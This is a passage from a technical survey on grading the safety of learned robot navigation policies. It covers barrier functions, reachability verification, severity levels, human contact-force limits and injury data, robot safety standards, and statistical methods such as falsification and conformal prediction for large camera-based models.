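A proof for 70 steps doesn't cover the 71st. In the wall example, however, a single calculation covers every future step. Let h be the distance that remains before a collision, which is the distance to the wall minus 0.3 m. Putting the policy into the motion formula gives:

next h = 0.5 × h + 0.1

If h is positive now, it will be positive after the next step, and so after every later one. Here h is a barrier function, one kind of certificate function. A barrier function is negative wherever there is a collision, and the robot's motion must never take it from zero or above to below zero. For continuous motion, the usual condition near the boundary is:

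rate of change of h ≥ −γ × h

The constant γ is positive. The closer h gets to zero, the more slowly it may fall, and at zero it must not fall.

For most robots, nobody knows a suitable formula for h, so researchers train a network to represent it. Training usually checks the condition only at sampled states, so the network may violate it elsewhere. When Nath, Yin and Chou used a learned barrier to correct a simulated ground robot's actions, only 46.4% of 1,000 runs were safe (*Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners*, 2025). In a racing-car test in *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis* (2025), the region that a learned barrier marked as safe included many collision states.

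Verifiers can check a learned barrier formally, but the result usually applies to one fixed arrangement of obstacles, as *Transferable Neural CBFs via Generalized Closure* (Bhave and Khound, 2026) explains. The paper describes the robot's state relative to each obstacle so that the same barrier works on new maps. This succeeds only if the description includes everything that affects the motion. For example, an aircraft approaching an obstacle from below can brake only by cutting thrust and letting gravity slow it, while one approaching from above can brake with its engine. In the paper's tests, a barrier that left out the direction of approach couldn't distinguish the two cases and led to collisions.

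Their final barrier worked on new maps with a simulated drone, but they checked it only at sampled states, so the evidence is statistical. They also assume that some action satisfies the condition for every obstacle at once, which may not be true in a narrow gap. Their barrier is a control barrier function, which shows only that a safe action exists. It can support a filter that overrides a policy's actions, but a measure of the policy would have to check the actions it chooses.

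### Weighting each start by how often it occurs

Measuring safety as the share of starting points that a program can prove safe gives common and rare starting points equal weight. Dong and colleagues address this with a two-level method for the BlueROV2, an underwater robot that steers itself into a docking cage.

At the first level, their program takes a small box of starting states, wide enough to cover the sensor error, and calculates a reachable tube for the docking. The start counts as unsafe if the tube touches the cage. The second level uses the operational profile, which gives the probability of each kind of start in use:

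failure probability = sum of (probability of each kind of start × its failure probability)

Suppose 70% of dockings begin straight in front of the cage, 20% slightly to one side and 10% at a sharp angle. If the failure probabilities for these starts are 0, 0.05 and 0.5, the overall failure probability is 0.7 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.06, or 6%. With equal weights it would be 18%. If strong currents changed the profile to 50%, 20% and 30%, the same policy would have an overall failure probability of 16%. A tube gives only a yes or no for each start, which the method can treat as a failure probability of 0 or 1.

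The team tested 500 starting states using data from a real water tank. Their faster version of POLAR, described in the last section, takes about 56 minutes to process 500 starting states on one processor core, instead of 18 hours.

The method was more pessimistic than random simulation. In simulation, a start counts as a failure only if the simulated path hits the cage. A tube also includes the paths from every other point in the starting box and, because it is an overestimate, some positions the robot can't reach. For some starts, the tube expanded rapidly and touched the cage even though the robot's actual position was not at the tube's edge.

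Part of the gap may therefore be real risk that the simulations missed, and part is calculation error, but the experiment doesn't separate the two. To avoid damage, the team ran the real robot only from starts that had passed the check, so these runs can't show how many of the rejected starts would have led to a crash.

The operational profile may also not reflect real use. The researchers built it by placing the robot at random starting points, but a robot that docks at sea may start from quite different positions. They checked after every 50 samples that the distribution was settling down, which shows only that they took enough samples of their own procedure.

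### What recent tools can prove

Nath and colleagues avoid the limit on network size by separating planning from steering. A large planner, which may have millions of parameters, proposes a path. A much smaller network, with two hidden layers of eight units in most of their tests, steers the robot along it. The program verifies only the small network on that path, and discards the path if the tube touches an obstacle.

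Safety was proved over 100 steps for several simulated robots. Verifying a ground robot's ten-second journey took 101 seconds, and verifying a five-second flight by a drone with twelve state variables took 36 minutes. A real wheeled robot stayed inside its calculated tube while following paths from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model that can plan from images and text. In simulation, 8 of 50 runs were safe when the robot followed such paths without checking them first.

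In another drone test, only seven of a million random simulations ended in a collision, while the calculated tube overlapped the obstacle immediately. Nath and colleagues present this as an advantage of verification. But an overlap shows only that a collision might be possible, and the seven simulated collisions confirmed that it was.

Once the library of tubes was built, checking it against a new arrangement of obstacles took 0.12 seconds. The tubes can be reused because the small network follows a fixed path and doesn't sense the obstacles. With a lidar policy, moving an obstacle changes the readings and therefore the actions, so the program would have to recalculate the tubes.

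*Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (Shen and Chou, 2026) presents DiffReach, which calculates many tubes at once on a graphics processor. It is fast enough to check planned movements while a robot is working. Shen and Chou tested it on systems described by up to 72 quantities and on real hardware that pushes a T-shaped object. They also penalise large tubes during training, which makes the networks easier to verify. The enclosure error can still build up over long journeys.

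### When a proof fails

All of these proofs need a model of how the robot moves. He and colleagues cite this requirement in explaining why they check only the policy's actions. Shen and Chou can use a network trained on recorded motion as the model, but the proof then applies to that network rather than to the real robot, which may move differently.

Most of the environments contain only fixed obstacles. Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik included moving ones in a drone task, but they gave the verifier the obstacles' exact motion. A person is much harder to include. Someone who can walk at 1.5 m/s in any direction could be anywhere within 3 m after two seconds, and a robot's tube would nearly always touch a circle that large in an ordinary room.

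When safety cannot be proved, simulation can give a statistical result. *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets* (2025) uses 1,000 simulated journeys per case to certify a controller among obstacles with 99.9% confidence. This does not mean that 99.9% of journeys would succeed. By a standard calculation, 1,000 journeys without a failure give 99.9% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 0.7%.

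A failed proof doesn't show that a policy is unsafe, and this matters most when comparing policies. Nath and colleagues found that larger networks followed a path more accurately and had smaller true reachable sets, but their calculated sets were larger. For a planner with 756 units, the calculated sets grew without limit while the robot's actual paths stayed within bounds. Ranking these networks by how much a verifier can prove could therefore put the least accurate one first.

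A safety measurement is more informative if it divides the starts into those proved safe, those that led to a crash in simulation, and those with neither result. Suppose 60% of policy G's starts are proved safe and 5% led to a crash, while the figures for policy H are 50% and 1%. The true safe share is then between 60% and 95% for G and between 50% and 99% for H, so either policy could be safer.

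## How can unsafe decisions be graded by severity?

Collision rates like the one in *CoCoNav* don't measure how hard the robot hits people or how many times it hits them in a run. Suppose two policies drive the same robot, and each hits a person's leg in one of a hundred runs, one at 0.1 m/s and the other at 1 m/s. Both policies have a collision rate of 1%, although the second impact carries a hundred times as much energy.

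Violation rates can also hide differences in severity. If a rule forbids driving towards a close obstacle, creeping forward and driving at full speed both count as violations. An analyst can grade severity by sorting the policy's possible actions into levels, or by calculating what a collision would do to a person.

### Nested sets of actions

*Advancing Neural Network Verification Through Hierarchical Safety Abstract Interpretation* (Marzari, Mastroeni and Farinelli, 2025) sorts the actions of a deep neural network (DNN) into levels, using a method called Abstract DNN-Verification. For each dangerous situation, the analyst chooses a set of safe actions, then a larger set that also includes tolerable ones. All other actions are unsafe. The verifier reports the strictest level that provably holds for every input in the situation.

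The paper's worked example is a network with three inputs and five outputs, which selects the output with the highest score. Outputs 2, 3 and 5 are safe, output 1 is tolerable and output 4 is unsafe. The first two inputs can be anything from 0 to 1. The table shows the score ranges from interval propagation before and after widening the third input's range.

| Output | Level | Score when the third input is 0.8 to 1 | Score when the third input is 0 to 1 |
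|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tolerable | 2.3 to 7.4 | 0.8 to 7.4 |
| 2 | Safe | 7.8 to 14.7 | 3.5 to 15.5 |
| 3 | Safe | 5.4 to 6.62 | 3.4 to 6.7 |
| 4 | Unsafe | −11 to −5.2 | −11 to −0.5 |
| 5 | Safe | 7.8 to 17.4 | 3.2 to 18.2 |

An output can't score highest if its maximum possible score is below another output's minimum. With the narrower input range, output 2 always scores at least 7.8, which rules out outputs 1, 3 and 4. The ranges don't show whether output 2 or output 5 scores highest, but both are safe, so the network is provably safe.

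With the wider range, output 2 could score as low as 3.5, so output 1 or 3 could have the highest score instead. Output 4 still can't, because its score never rises above −0.5. The verifier can therefore prove that the network's choice is always at least tolerable, but not that it is always safe. An ordinary yes/no check would be inconclusive here and would have to start splitting the input range.

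Interval propagation often makes the ranges too wide, so an overlap alone doesn't prove that the network ever selects output 1. Marzari and colleagues therefore mapped the input set and found a small region where the network does select it.

The ranges of the other two inputs were also widened, one at a time. Extending the first input's range to 1.8 lowered the result to tolerable, while extending the second's to 1.8 left it at safe. Engineers can use a test like this to find which sensor errors matter most.

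### A robot following a person

The team then tested a publicly released policy in Habitat 3.0, a simulator of indoor spaces. The robot has to follow a simulated person without colliding. The policy receives images from depth cameras and a signal that shows whether a person is in view. It processes the images with ResNet18, a standard image network, uses an LSTM as its memory, and outputs a driving speed and a turning speed.

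From recorded runs, the researchers picked three dangerous situations and set speed limits for each level. They give no units for the speeds.

| Situation | Safe | Tolerable |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The person walks towards the robot | Reverse at 0.4 or faster, turn at 0 to 0.1 | Reverse at 0.4 or faster, turn at any speed |
| 2. The person walks away | Drive forward at 0.4 or faster, turn at 0 to 0.1 | Drive forward or stand still, turn at any speed |
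| 3. The person approaches from behind | Drive forward or stay in place, turn at 0.1 or faster | Anything except reversing faster than 0.4 |

They disturbed the camera images in three ways:

- A light patch brightens a square of 16 × 16 pixels, up to pure white.
- Small noise changes every input value by up to 0.08.
- A sensor failure turns each pixel in a square of 32 × 32 black with a probability of 30%.

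| Situation | Light patch | Small noise | Failed pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The person walks towards the robot | Tolerable | Tolerable | Unsafe |
| 2. The person walks away | Safe | Tolerable | Tolerable |
| 3. The person approaches from behind | Safe | Safe | Safe |

In the first situation, the policy would fail a yes/no test under all three disturbances, but the severity levels show that failed pixels are the worst. With the light patch or the noise, the robot still backs away fast enough but may turn while doing so. With failed pixels, it may not back away fast enough, and the person could walk into it.

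This ranking depends on how strong the researchers made each disturbance. The square of failed pixels covers four times the area of the light patch, and a larger light patch or stronger noise might have been just as harmful. For this experiment, the researchers used ε-ProVe, the sampling method described earlier, which gives a statistical guarantee instead of a proof.

### Using levels to compare policies

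Marzari and colleagues acknowledge that the levels reflect the analyst's judgement. In the third situation, for example, reversing at up to 0.4 without turning counts as tolerable even though a person is approaching from behind. Another analyst could reasonably call it unsafe. In the second situation, standing still is rated only tolerable, although it can hardly hurt someone who is walking away, so the levels there partly measure how well the robot follows the person.

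Adding severity levels doesn't make the problem easier in the worst case, where it is provably still NP-complete. In practice, levels can save time because the verifier can stop as soon as all the remaining outputs belong to an acceptable level. In a test of 50 checks on an image classifier, with slight changes to every pixel and a limit of 100 seconds per check, 12 checks timed out when the classifier had to name the exact class, compared with 4 when it only had to avoid confusing animals with vehicles. The second requirement is easier to verify, but meeting it is a weaker result.

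The Habitat experiment ranks disturbances to one policy, but the same levels could compare policies. Both policies would have to face the same situations and disturbances, with the levels fixed in advance. Suppose the results for 100 situations are:

| Policy | Safe | Tolerable | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| J | 80 | 18 | 2 |
| K | 80 | 5 | 15 |

A yes/no test gives each policy 80 passes. The severity levels show that J is better, because most of its failures are tolerable and most of K's are not. If K were safe in 85 situations and unsafe in 10, the ranking would depend on how much worse an unsafe action is than a tolerable one, and on how often each situation occurs.

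A team could also calculate two violation rates, one for each level: the share of inputs for which the policy's action isn't safe, and the share for which it isn't even tolerable.

### Speed, energy and force

Limits on physical contact can give the severity levels a firmer basis. ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification for industrial robots that work beside people, sets a maximum force and pressure for each part of the body. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026) traces these limits partly to a University of Mainz study in which researchers pressed slowly on 29 parts of the body in 100 healthy adults and recorded when the pressure began to hurt.

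People can tolerate more force in a brief impact, so the limits for contact shorter than half a second are at least twice as high as those for longer contact. For the back of the hand, the limit is 280 N for the first half-second and 140 N after that, according to *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022).

To turn a force limit into a speed limit, ISO/TS 15066 treats the body part as a spring. The stiffness of the spring determines how much energy it can absorb before the force reaches the limit:

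maximum energy = (force limit)² / (2 × stiffness)

The energy that goes into the spring depends on the closing speed and on both masses:

impact energy = ½ × reduced mass × (closing speed)²

reduced mass = (robot mass × body mass) / (robot mass + body mass)

Suppose a 20 kg robot hits a person's leg, which has a force limit of 250 N and a stiffness of 50,000 N/m. The leg can absorb 0.625 J before the force exceeds the limit. For legs, ISO/TS 15066 uses the mass of the whole body, 75 kg, because a standing person can't easily pull a leg back. This gives a reduced mass of 15.8 kg, so the robot can hit the leg at up to 0.28 m/s without exceeding the limit. A 5 kg robot could hit it at up to 0.52 m/s.

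The speed limit is lower if the robot traps the leg against a wall. The leg can't move back, so Zanella and colleagues recommend treating the body mass as infinite and using the lower force limit for longer contact. If that force limit is 125 N, the 20 kg robot's maximum speed drops to about 0.13 m/s.

If the robot in the opening example also weighs 20 kg, the touch at 0.1 m/s has an energy of 0.08 J and a peak force of about 89 N. The impact at 1 m/s has an energy of 7.9 J and a peak force of about 890 N. Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*, turn such forces into a signed score:

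force margin = 1 − (contact force / force limit)

The gentle touch scores 0.64 and the hard impact about −2.6. A positive score means the robot stayed within the limit, as with the robustness score of signal temporal logic.

An analyst could use such limits to define the verifier's levels. With a person's leg just ahead of the 20 kg robot, stopping or turning away would be safe, driving forward at up to 0.28 m/s tolerable, and driving faster unsafe. These levels would assume the person is standing still. If the person walks into the robot at 1 m/s, the closing speed is at least 1 m/s even if the robot stops.

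### Pain and injury

The limits in ISO/TS 15066 are meant to prevent pain, which begins at lower forces than injury. A collision above these limits may therefore cause pain without injury.

Paez-Granados and Billard (2022), in *Crash test-based assessment of injury risks for adults and children*, measured injury risks by driving a service robot into crash-test dummies. At 3.1 m/s, a child had a 50% risk of serious chest injury, a 20% risk of serious neck injury and a 14% risk of serious head injury. An adult had a 33% risk of a broken shin bone. Both could also suffer severe head injuries from falling, which a force limit for the leg doesn't cover. The researchers estimate that speeds below 1.5 m/s would reduce the risks of injury from the impact to below 5%. That is more than five times the speed limit in the leg example, though the robots and assumptions differ.

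Energy alone also doesn't determine how much an impact hurts. Zanella and colleagues compare a needle with a foam ball that delivers the same energy. The needle causes sharp pain because it concentrates the force on a tiny area. The force limits in ISO/TS 15066 assume a contact area of no more than 1 cm², and a sharp edge or a tool on the robot can make that area much smaller.

The specification is also ambiguous about which force limit applies. According to *ISO/TS 15066: How Different Interpretations Affect Risk Assessment* (2022), some passages distinguish the two kinds of contact by whether the body part can move away, and others by how long the force lasts. If the robot briefly hits a trapped hand, the two criteria can give limits that differ by a factor of two.

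### Which standards apply to mobile robots?

The applicable standard depends mainly on where the robot works and whom it may meet. A hotel delivery robot falls under ISO 13482, which covers service robots. In June 2026, the 2014 edition was still in force and ISO listed its replacement as a final draft awaiting approval.

An earlier draft of the new edition, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), covers robots that travel at up to 20 km/h. It has separate requirements for collisions, physical contact, navigation and autonomous decisions. The manufacturer must assess the severity of the possible harm, its probability and the chance of avoiding it to determine how reliable the robot's safety controls must be. The draft defines a hazardous speed as one that creates an unacceptable risk, so the threshold depends on the robot and its surroundings.

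Driverless industrial trucks, which carry goods in warehouses and factories, come under ISO 3691-4:2023. ISO 10218 covers industrial robots, and its first part excludes service robots and household products that the public can access, according to ANSI, the US standards institute. The second part, revised in 2025, includes the force and pressure limits from ISO/TS 15066 unchanged. It now treats safe collaboration as a property of the whole application, including the task and any tools, rather than of the robot alone, so a policy can't comply by itself.

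A new US standard completed a series of safety standards for industrial mobile robots in September 2026. It sets out what companies must do to operate the robots safely day to day, according to Automation World's *New ANSI Standard Completes Industrial Mobile Robot Safety Series* (2026). ISO is also drafting safety requirements common to service and industrial robots.

The most detailed force limits come from a workplace standard and rest partly on tests with healthy adults. A team grading a household robot with these limits can't assume that they protect children or frail people. For example, Pagliarani and colleagues argue that contact near a premature baby's head would require evidence specific to such babies.

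### Scoring policies by how hard they hit

In simulation, a team can calculate impact energy from the speed at contact and the two masses. Grzeskowiak, Gonon and colleagues (2021) did this in *Crowd against the machine* for a small wheeled robot with a top speed of 1 m/s in a crowded corridor. They compared three hand-written methods. One drives straight to the goal and ignores people, the Dynamic Window Approach treats people as stationary, and RVO predicts where they will move next. The last column below is the energy per second divided by collisions per second.

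| Method | Collisions per second | Impact energy per second | Energy per collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal | 0.624 | 2.57 J | 4.1 J |
| Dynamic Window Approach | 0.610 | 2.29 J | 3.7 J |
| RVO | 0.311 | 0.90 J | 2.9 J |

Both measures rank the methods in the same order. Compared with driving straight ahead, RVO halves the number of collisions but cuts the energy by 65%, because its collisions are also gentler.

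The energy figures depend on the assumed masses. The team used 20 kg for the robot and 13 kg for a person's lower leg. With the 75 kg that ISO/TS 15066 gives for the lower leg, the same impact would have twice the energy. Summing energy over many collisions can also mislead. With the 75 kg value, ten touches at 0.1 m/s total 0.8 J, which is above the 0.625 J limit for a single impact, although each touch is far below it. The share of collisions above the limit and the most severe collision are easier to interpret.

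Similar scores for learned navigation policies seem to be rare. One of the closest examples, *Collision-Aware Humanoid Whole-Body Control under Imperfect Tracking Targets* (2026), compares learned controllers for humanoid robots by the average force on each part of the robot's body. The Blind controller had relatively severe torso collisions. The RECAL controller almost eliminated these, and its remaining contacts were much lighter and mostly with the arms. Some controllers followed their target movements closely only because they kept pushing through obstacles, so measuring accuracy alone would have favoured them.

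Other researchers build severity into training. In *Hybrid Motion Planning with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Robot Navigation* (2025), the penalty for a collision is 1 for a fixed obstacle, 1.5 for an adult, 2 for a bicycle and 2.5 for a child. The penalty doesn't depend on speed, so the policy receives the same penalty for brushing against a child as for hitting one at full speed.

The most severe level can be the hardest to test, because serious collisions are rare. *Adaptive Cost-Sensitive Machine Learning for Autonomous Robot Navigation Failure Prediction* (2026) describes a program that warns of path deviations, near misses and collisions, and assigns a penalty of 25 to a missed collision. The main simulation produced no collisions, so the researchers ran another with more obstacles, higher speeds and weaker avoidance in a quarter of the runs. Collisions still made up only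 0.06% of the time steps. Weighting failures by severity raised the share of collisions detected from 85.0% to 98.4%, but it also produced false alarms in 80% of the cases where nothing went wrong.

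## Can large camera-based navigation models be measured the same way?

Researchers can calculate clearance, time to collision and impact energy for any robot from a record of the run alone. Formal verification and violation rates are harder to apply to large camera-based models. Both require an analyst to specify a set of inputs, which is difficult for camera images, and proofs get slower as networks grow.

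### Writing a safety rule for images

For the TurtleBot, an obstacle straight ahead means a front lidar reading between 0.135 and 0.185 m. A camera doesn't measure this distance directly. A 112 × 112-pixel grayscale image consists of 12,544 brightness values, and the obstacle could be a chair leg, a glass door or a person in a dark coat.

Separate ranges for each pixel can't describe such a set. Suppose a wall fills the whole view and may be either black or white. The smallest box that contains both images lets every pixel take any brightness, so it also contains every picture of an empty corridor. A rule against driving forward for any image in that box would forbid driving forward at all.

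Researchers therefore use narrower sets. The most common approach starts from one recorded image and lets each pixel change slightly. Bukhari, Flinkow and colleagues (2024), in *Creating a Formally Verified Neural Network for Autonomous Navigation*, used a rule of this kind:

if no pixel changes by more than ε, no output changes by more than δ

This rule covers only near-copies of images that someone has recorded, and it doesn't mention obstacles.

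Another approach calculates the range of each pixel's brightness as the camera moves slightly. VNN-COMP, the annual competition for verifiers, includes a test set of this kind called MetaRoom. Its camera movements are tiny, for example 0.01 mm in either direction or a turn of 0.00025°. A proof for the first of these covers 0.02 mm, so covering one metre of straight travel in a single room would take 50,000 proofs.

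A third approach feeds the policy pictures from an image generator, a network that produces a picture from a few numbers, such as the distance to a car and some settings for the scene's appearance. The verifier treats the generator and the policy as one network, so the distance to the car is again a single bounded input. But the proof covers only pictures that the generator can produce, which leaves out glass doors if the generator never produces one.

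### How large are the networks?

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "stop by the kitchen table", and outputs the robot's movements. *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (Wang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) lists recent navigation models, most of which build on language models with seven or eight billion parameters. Qwen-RobotNav has versions with four and eight billion parameters. The TurtleBot's network has 483 parameters, and the reachability check in VIA was limited to hidden layers of 26 units.

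Bukhari and colleagues tried to verify a camera network between these extremes. They used a JetBot, a small wheeled robot, to take 385 photographs of a Lego road, and trained a network to locate the centre of the track. To make verification easier, they shrank the photographs and removed the colour. The network still had 234,136 parameters and about 16,000 ReLUs, roughly 500 times as many as the TurtleBot's network.

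None of the tools produced a useful proof. α,β-CROWN needed modification because it was designed for networks that choose between categories, and this one outputs coordinates. Of four other verifiers, two didn't support the network's structure, one stopped with an error and one gave no answer. Another tool, NNV, did calculate bounds. With ε = 0.001, it placed the track's centre between pixels 9 and 107 horizontally and 19 and 97 vertically. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, that ε is about a quarter of one step on the usual 256-step scale. With ε = 0.01, the range covered the whole image.

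The team also trained a version with the rule as an extra goal. This version resisted attacks better, but its bounds were no tighter. Bukhari and colleagues see the wide bounds as a sign that the network is sensitive to small changes, but they could equally come from the tool's overestimates.

### What verifiers could handle in 2026

Verifiers have improved considerably since then. The table shows how the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, did on some of the test sets that Ladner and colleagues describe in their report on VNN-COMP 2026. A check counts as solved if the tool found a proof or a counterexample. The time limits are averages.

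| Test set | Parameters | Inputs | What the rule concerns | Time limit per check | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinearizeNN | 203,000 | 4 | Steering of a taxiing aircraft, with generated images | 15 min | 60 of 60 |
| cGAN | 0.5 to 68 million | 5 | Distance to a car, estimated from generated images | 17 min | 20 of 21 |
| MetaRoom | 0.5 to 7.4 million | 5,376 | Naming an object while the camera moves slightly | 3.5 min | 99 of 100 |
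| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | Naming an object after slight changes to every pixel | 100 s | 123 of 200 |
| VGG16 | 138 million | 150,528 | Naming an object after changes to one or more pixels | 20 min | 18 of 18 |

A network's parameter count alone is a poor predictor of how hard it is to check. The cGAN networks are large, but only five numbers can vary. The vision transformers are about 1,800 times smaller than VGG16, yet α,β-CROWN left more than a third of their checks undecided. This exaggerates the contrast, because the α,β-CROWN team proposed the transformer set and had removed the easy cases from it. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 checks, but the set contains few known counterexamples that could expose a wrong proof.

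The transformer results matter because navigation models also use transformers, networks that compare every part of their input with every other part. A model with seven billion parameters is about 50 times the size of VGG16 and about 90,000 times the size of the transformers tested.

Widening a network can also make proofs harder. On one set of 10,000 image checks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each, α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 6.6% of the checks for a standard network and 14.3% for a wider one. For a pair of networks trained to resist larger changes, it ran out of time on about 1.3% at both widths.

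Most of these rules also concern a single output. In *ARCH-COMP26 AINNCS*, Sasaki contrasts VNN-COMP with a separate contest for closed-loop behaviour. For a policy that steers using a depth camera, the nearest equivalent is the Habitat test of severity levels, which relied on sampling.

### What is known about collisions

Papers on language-guided navigation usually report whether the robot arrived, how direct its path was, and how closely it followed the described route. According to Pham and colleagues, these measures don't show whether the robot touched anything, how much clearance it kept, or how often a person had to take over.

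Papers that count contact may still miss most of it. Some programs record a collision only if the robot fails to move. In simulators that let the robot slide along a wall, this method missed the contact in 78% to 88% of the runs that had any. For an agent called ETP-R1, it would find contact in 6.4% of successful runs, while the simulator's own record shows contact in 41.7%.

Real-world figures are rarer. Wang and colleagues tested two systems on a wheeled robot in ten places, including a library, a café and a garden, with 100 runs each. JanusVLN, built on a seven-billion-parameter model, steers using a single colour camera. CLASH uses a panoramic camera to choose waypoints, then drives to them using a lidar and a map it builds along the way.

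| System | Success in simulation | Success on the real robot | Stopped at the right place | Collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JanusVLN | 61% | 22% | 17% | 51% |
| CLASH | 66% | 51% | 37% | 7% |

The fourth column adds a condition to ordinary success. If a robot told to stop outside a door stops just inside it, the run counts as a success under the usual 3 m threshold but not under the added condition.

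JanusVLN hit something in about half its runs, a problem its success rate in simulation didn't reveal. The comparison doesn't show that large models are inherently less safe, because CLASH also had better sensors and a map. The team ended each run at the first collision, so the figures don't show how many collisions a robot would have had over a full run.

### Searching for failures

When a safety proof is infeasible, a program can search for failures instead. Researchers call this falsification. The analyst chooses what may vary, such as the robot's start, the lighting and the position of a chair. The program simulates a run, scores it by the robot's smallest clearance or by signal temporal logic, then tries settings that are likely to score lower.

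The lowest score found can serve as a grade, for example a clearance of 4 cm in the worst of 5,000 runs. The true worst case may be even lower, so more searching may lower the grade but cannot raise it. Manganaris and colleagues class falsification as weaker than verification because failing to find a violation does not prove that none exists. To compare policies fairly, a team has to give each the same settings and the same number of simulated runs.

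The SobolBox tool shows how well such a search can work, though it tests single outputs rather than whole journeys. It spreads test inputs evenly over the allowed ranges, then searches near the inputs that gave the most extreme outputs, without looking inside the network. In VNN-COMP 2026, it found 10 of the 12 known counterexamples for the cGAN networks and gave wrong answers on the other two. On a sentence classifier with 30 inputs, it found only 203 of 662.

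### Bounds from calibration runs

Conformal prediction turns a set of test runs into a bound that holds with a chosen probability. Suppose a camera system estimates the distance to obstacles. In each of 99 calibration runs, the team records the largest amount by which the system overestimated the distance. It then sorts the 99 errors and picks the one at position k:

k = (number of runs + 1) × (1 − δ), rounded up

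δ is the accepted chance of failure. For δ = 5%, k is 95. If the 95th smallest error is 12 cm, then with at least 95% probability, the system won't overestimate any distance by more than 12 cm in the next run. Subtracting 12 cm from every estimate gives a cautious estimate of the clearance.

The argument doesn't depend on how the network works, so it applies to a model of any size. It assumes that the runs are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of the 99 old runs and the new one is equally likely. The new run's error is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, and in 95 of them it is no larger than the bound.

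A new building, a new camera or a change in the season can break this assumption. Using the bound can also break it, if the robot then drives differently and sees different things. Images from the same run aren't exchangeable with those from another run, so the example uses one error per run.

The 95% is also an average across situations, so a robot could meet it overall and still exceed the bound at every glass door. High confidence needs many runs because k can't exceed the number of runs. With the 100 runs that Wang and colleagues made per system, the method supports at most 99% confidence, and 99.9% would need at least 999 runs.

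The runway proof by Lin and colleagues used a related idea, but its band covered 99.68% of errors on single images. Over a journey of 200 images with independent errors, the chance of at least one error falling outside the band would be about 47%. A bound on whole runs avoids this problem.

NNV now offers conformal prediction for networks and input sets too large for its exact methods, but the resulting guarantees are only probabilistic.

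### Learned estimates of distance from failure

Another substitute is a second network that estimates, from the current image, how close the robot will come to an obstacle later in the run. Each training image is labelled with the smallest clearance recorded from that moment onward. The network gives a safety grade in metres for every moment, like the Hamilton–Jacobi value described earlier, but without the same guarantee. The estimate may be wrong, especially in places unlike the training data.

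Verifiers can check such networks only when they are small and take a few exact quantities as input instead of images. One VNN-COMP test set contains 12 learned safety certificates, each with 1,000 to 4,000 parameters and two to six inputs. The best tools proved six valid and found counterexamples to the other six. An unchecked certificate for a camera robot could easily have similar errors.

A policy's own confidence would be a simpler warning signal, but in tests by Pham and colleagues, the policies' outputs predicted collisions less well than clearance calculated from depth cameras. They tested how well several signals predicted a collision within the next three movements. Each signal's score was the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen dangerous moment above a harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5. Across six agents, the policies' outputs scored between 0.30 and 0.67, while clearance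 scored between 0.76 and 0.83. A learned estimate would have to beat this simple geometric calculation to be worth using.

### A small controller that can take over

The large model can also drive with a small controller that brakes or turns away when a collision is near. A team then verifies only the small controller, from every situation in which it might take over. The team can measure the share of those situations that the controller provably handles, and can use how often it has to intervene as a measure of the large model. The proof applies to the combined system, not to the large model alone, and it holds only if the robot detects the obstacle in time.

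Pham and colleagues built an unverified controller of this kind. It blocks a forward step if the depth cameras show that the step would leave less than 5 cm of clearance, or if the robot has already got stuck at the same spot. It then turns the robot towards free space, moves it one step and returns control to the policy. The table shows the results in simulation without sliding.

| Agent | Success without and with the controller | Steps with a collision, per run | Separate collisions, per run | Movements chosen by the controller |
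|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETP-R1 | 50.5% → 57.4% | 18.1 → 3.2 | 2.60 → 2.65 | 8.4% |
| OmniNav | 31.4% → 60.7% | 18.7 → 7.1 | 3.36 → 6.27 | 20.1% |
| StreamVLN | 27.7% → 50.1% | 201.5 → 6.8 | 46.78 → 6.29 | 18.4% |
| CMA | 12.1% → 24.7% | 299.8 → 6.3 | 3.63 → 5.78 | 11.7% |

The controller prevented most collision steps, largely by stopping robots from repeatedly pushing against the same wall. But OmniNav and CMA had more separate collisions with the controller than without it.

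How often the controller intervenes is also a weak measure of the underlying policy's safety. Without the controller, CMA had by far the most collision steps, yet the controller chose fewer movements for CMA than for OmniNav or StreamVLN, probably because one intervention can end a long series of pushes against an obstacle.

Between 49% and 62% of the remaining collision steps happened during the controller's escape moves, when the robot met a boundary that the depth cameras hadn't shown. With perfect knowledge of the obstacles, ETP-R1 averaged 0.24 collision steps per run instead of 3.2. A proof about the controller's steering would not have removed these collisions, because the errors were in sensing. If the controller uses lidar, its rules are again simple bounds on distances, and the methods from the earlier sections apply.

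### Do simulated rankings hold on real robots?

Most of these measures rely on simulation, so it matters whether simulation puts policies in the same order as real trials do. Researchers often report the Pearson correlation between simulated and real success rates, which is 1 when the points lie exactly on a rising line. They also use the mean maximum rank violation, or MMRV. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) defines the violation for a pair of policies:

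violation = difference in real success rate if simulation orders the pair wrongly, otherwise 0

MMRV takes each policy's largest violation and averages these over all policies. Suppose policies L, M and N succeed in 80%, 70% and 40% of real trials, and in 60%, 65% and 30% of simulated trials. The simulation wrongly ranks M above L, and their real success rates differ by 0.10. The largest violation is therefore 0.10 for both L and M, and 0 for N, so the MMRV is about 0.067.

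Recent results for robot arms are mostly encouraging:

- *RoboWorld* (2026) replaced real trials with a learned video simulator. For eight policies, its scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.989 with a real-world leaderboard.
- *MolmoSpaces* (2026) found a correlation of 0.96 with 752 real trials of picking up objects. The evidence for opening and closing things was weaker.
- *DREAM* (2026) ranked three policies correctly on two tasks, although simulated success was mostly 7 to 14 percentage points too low.
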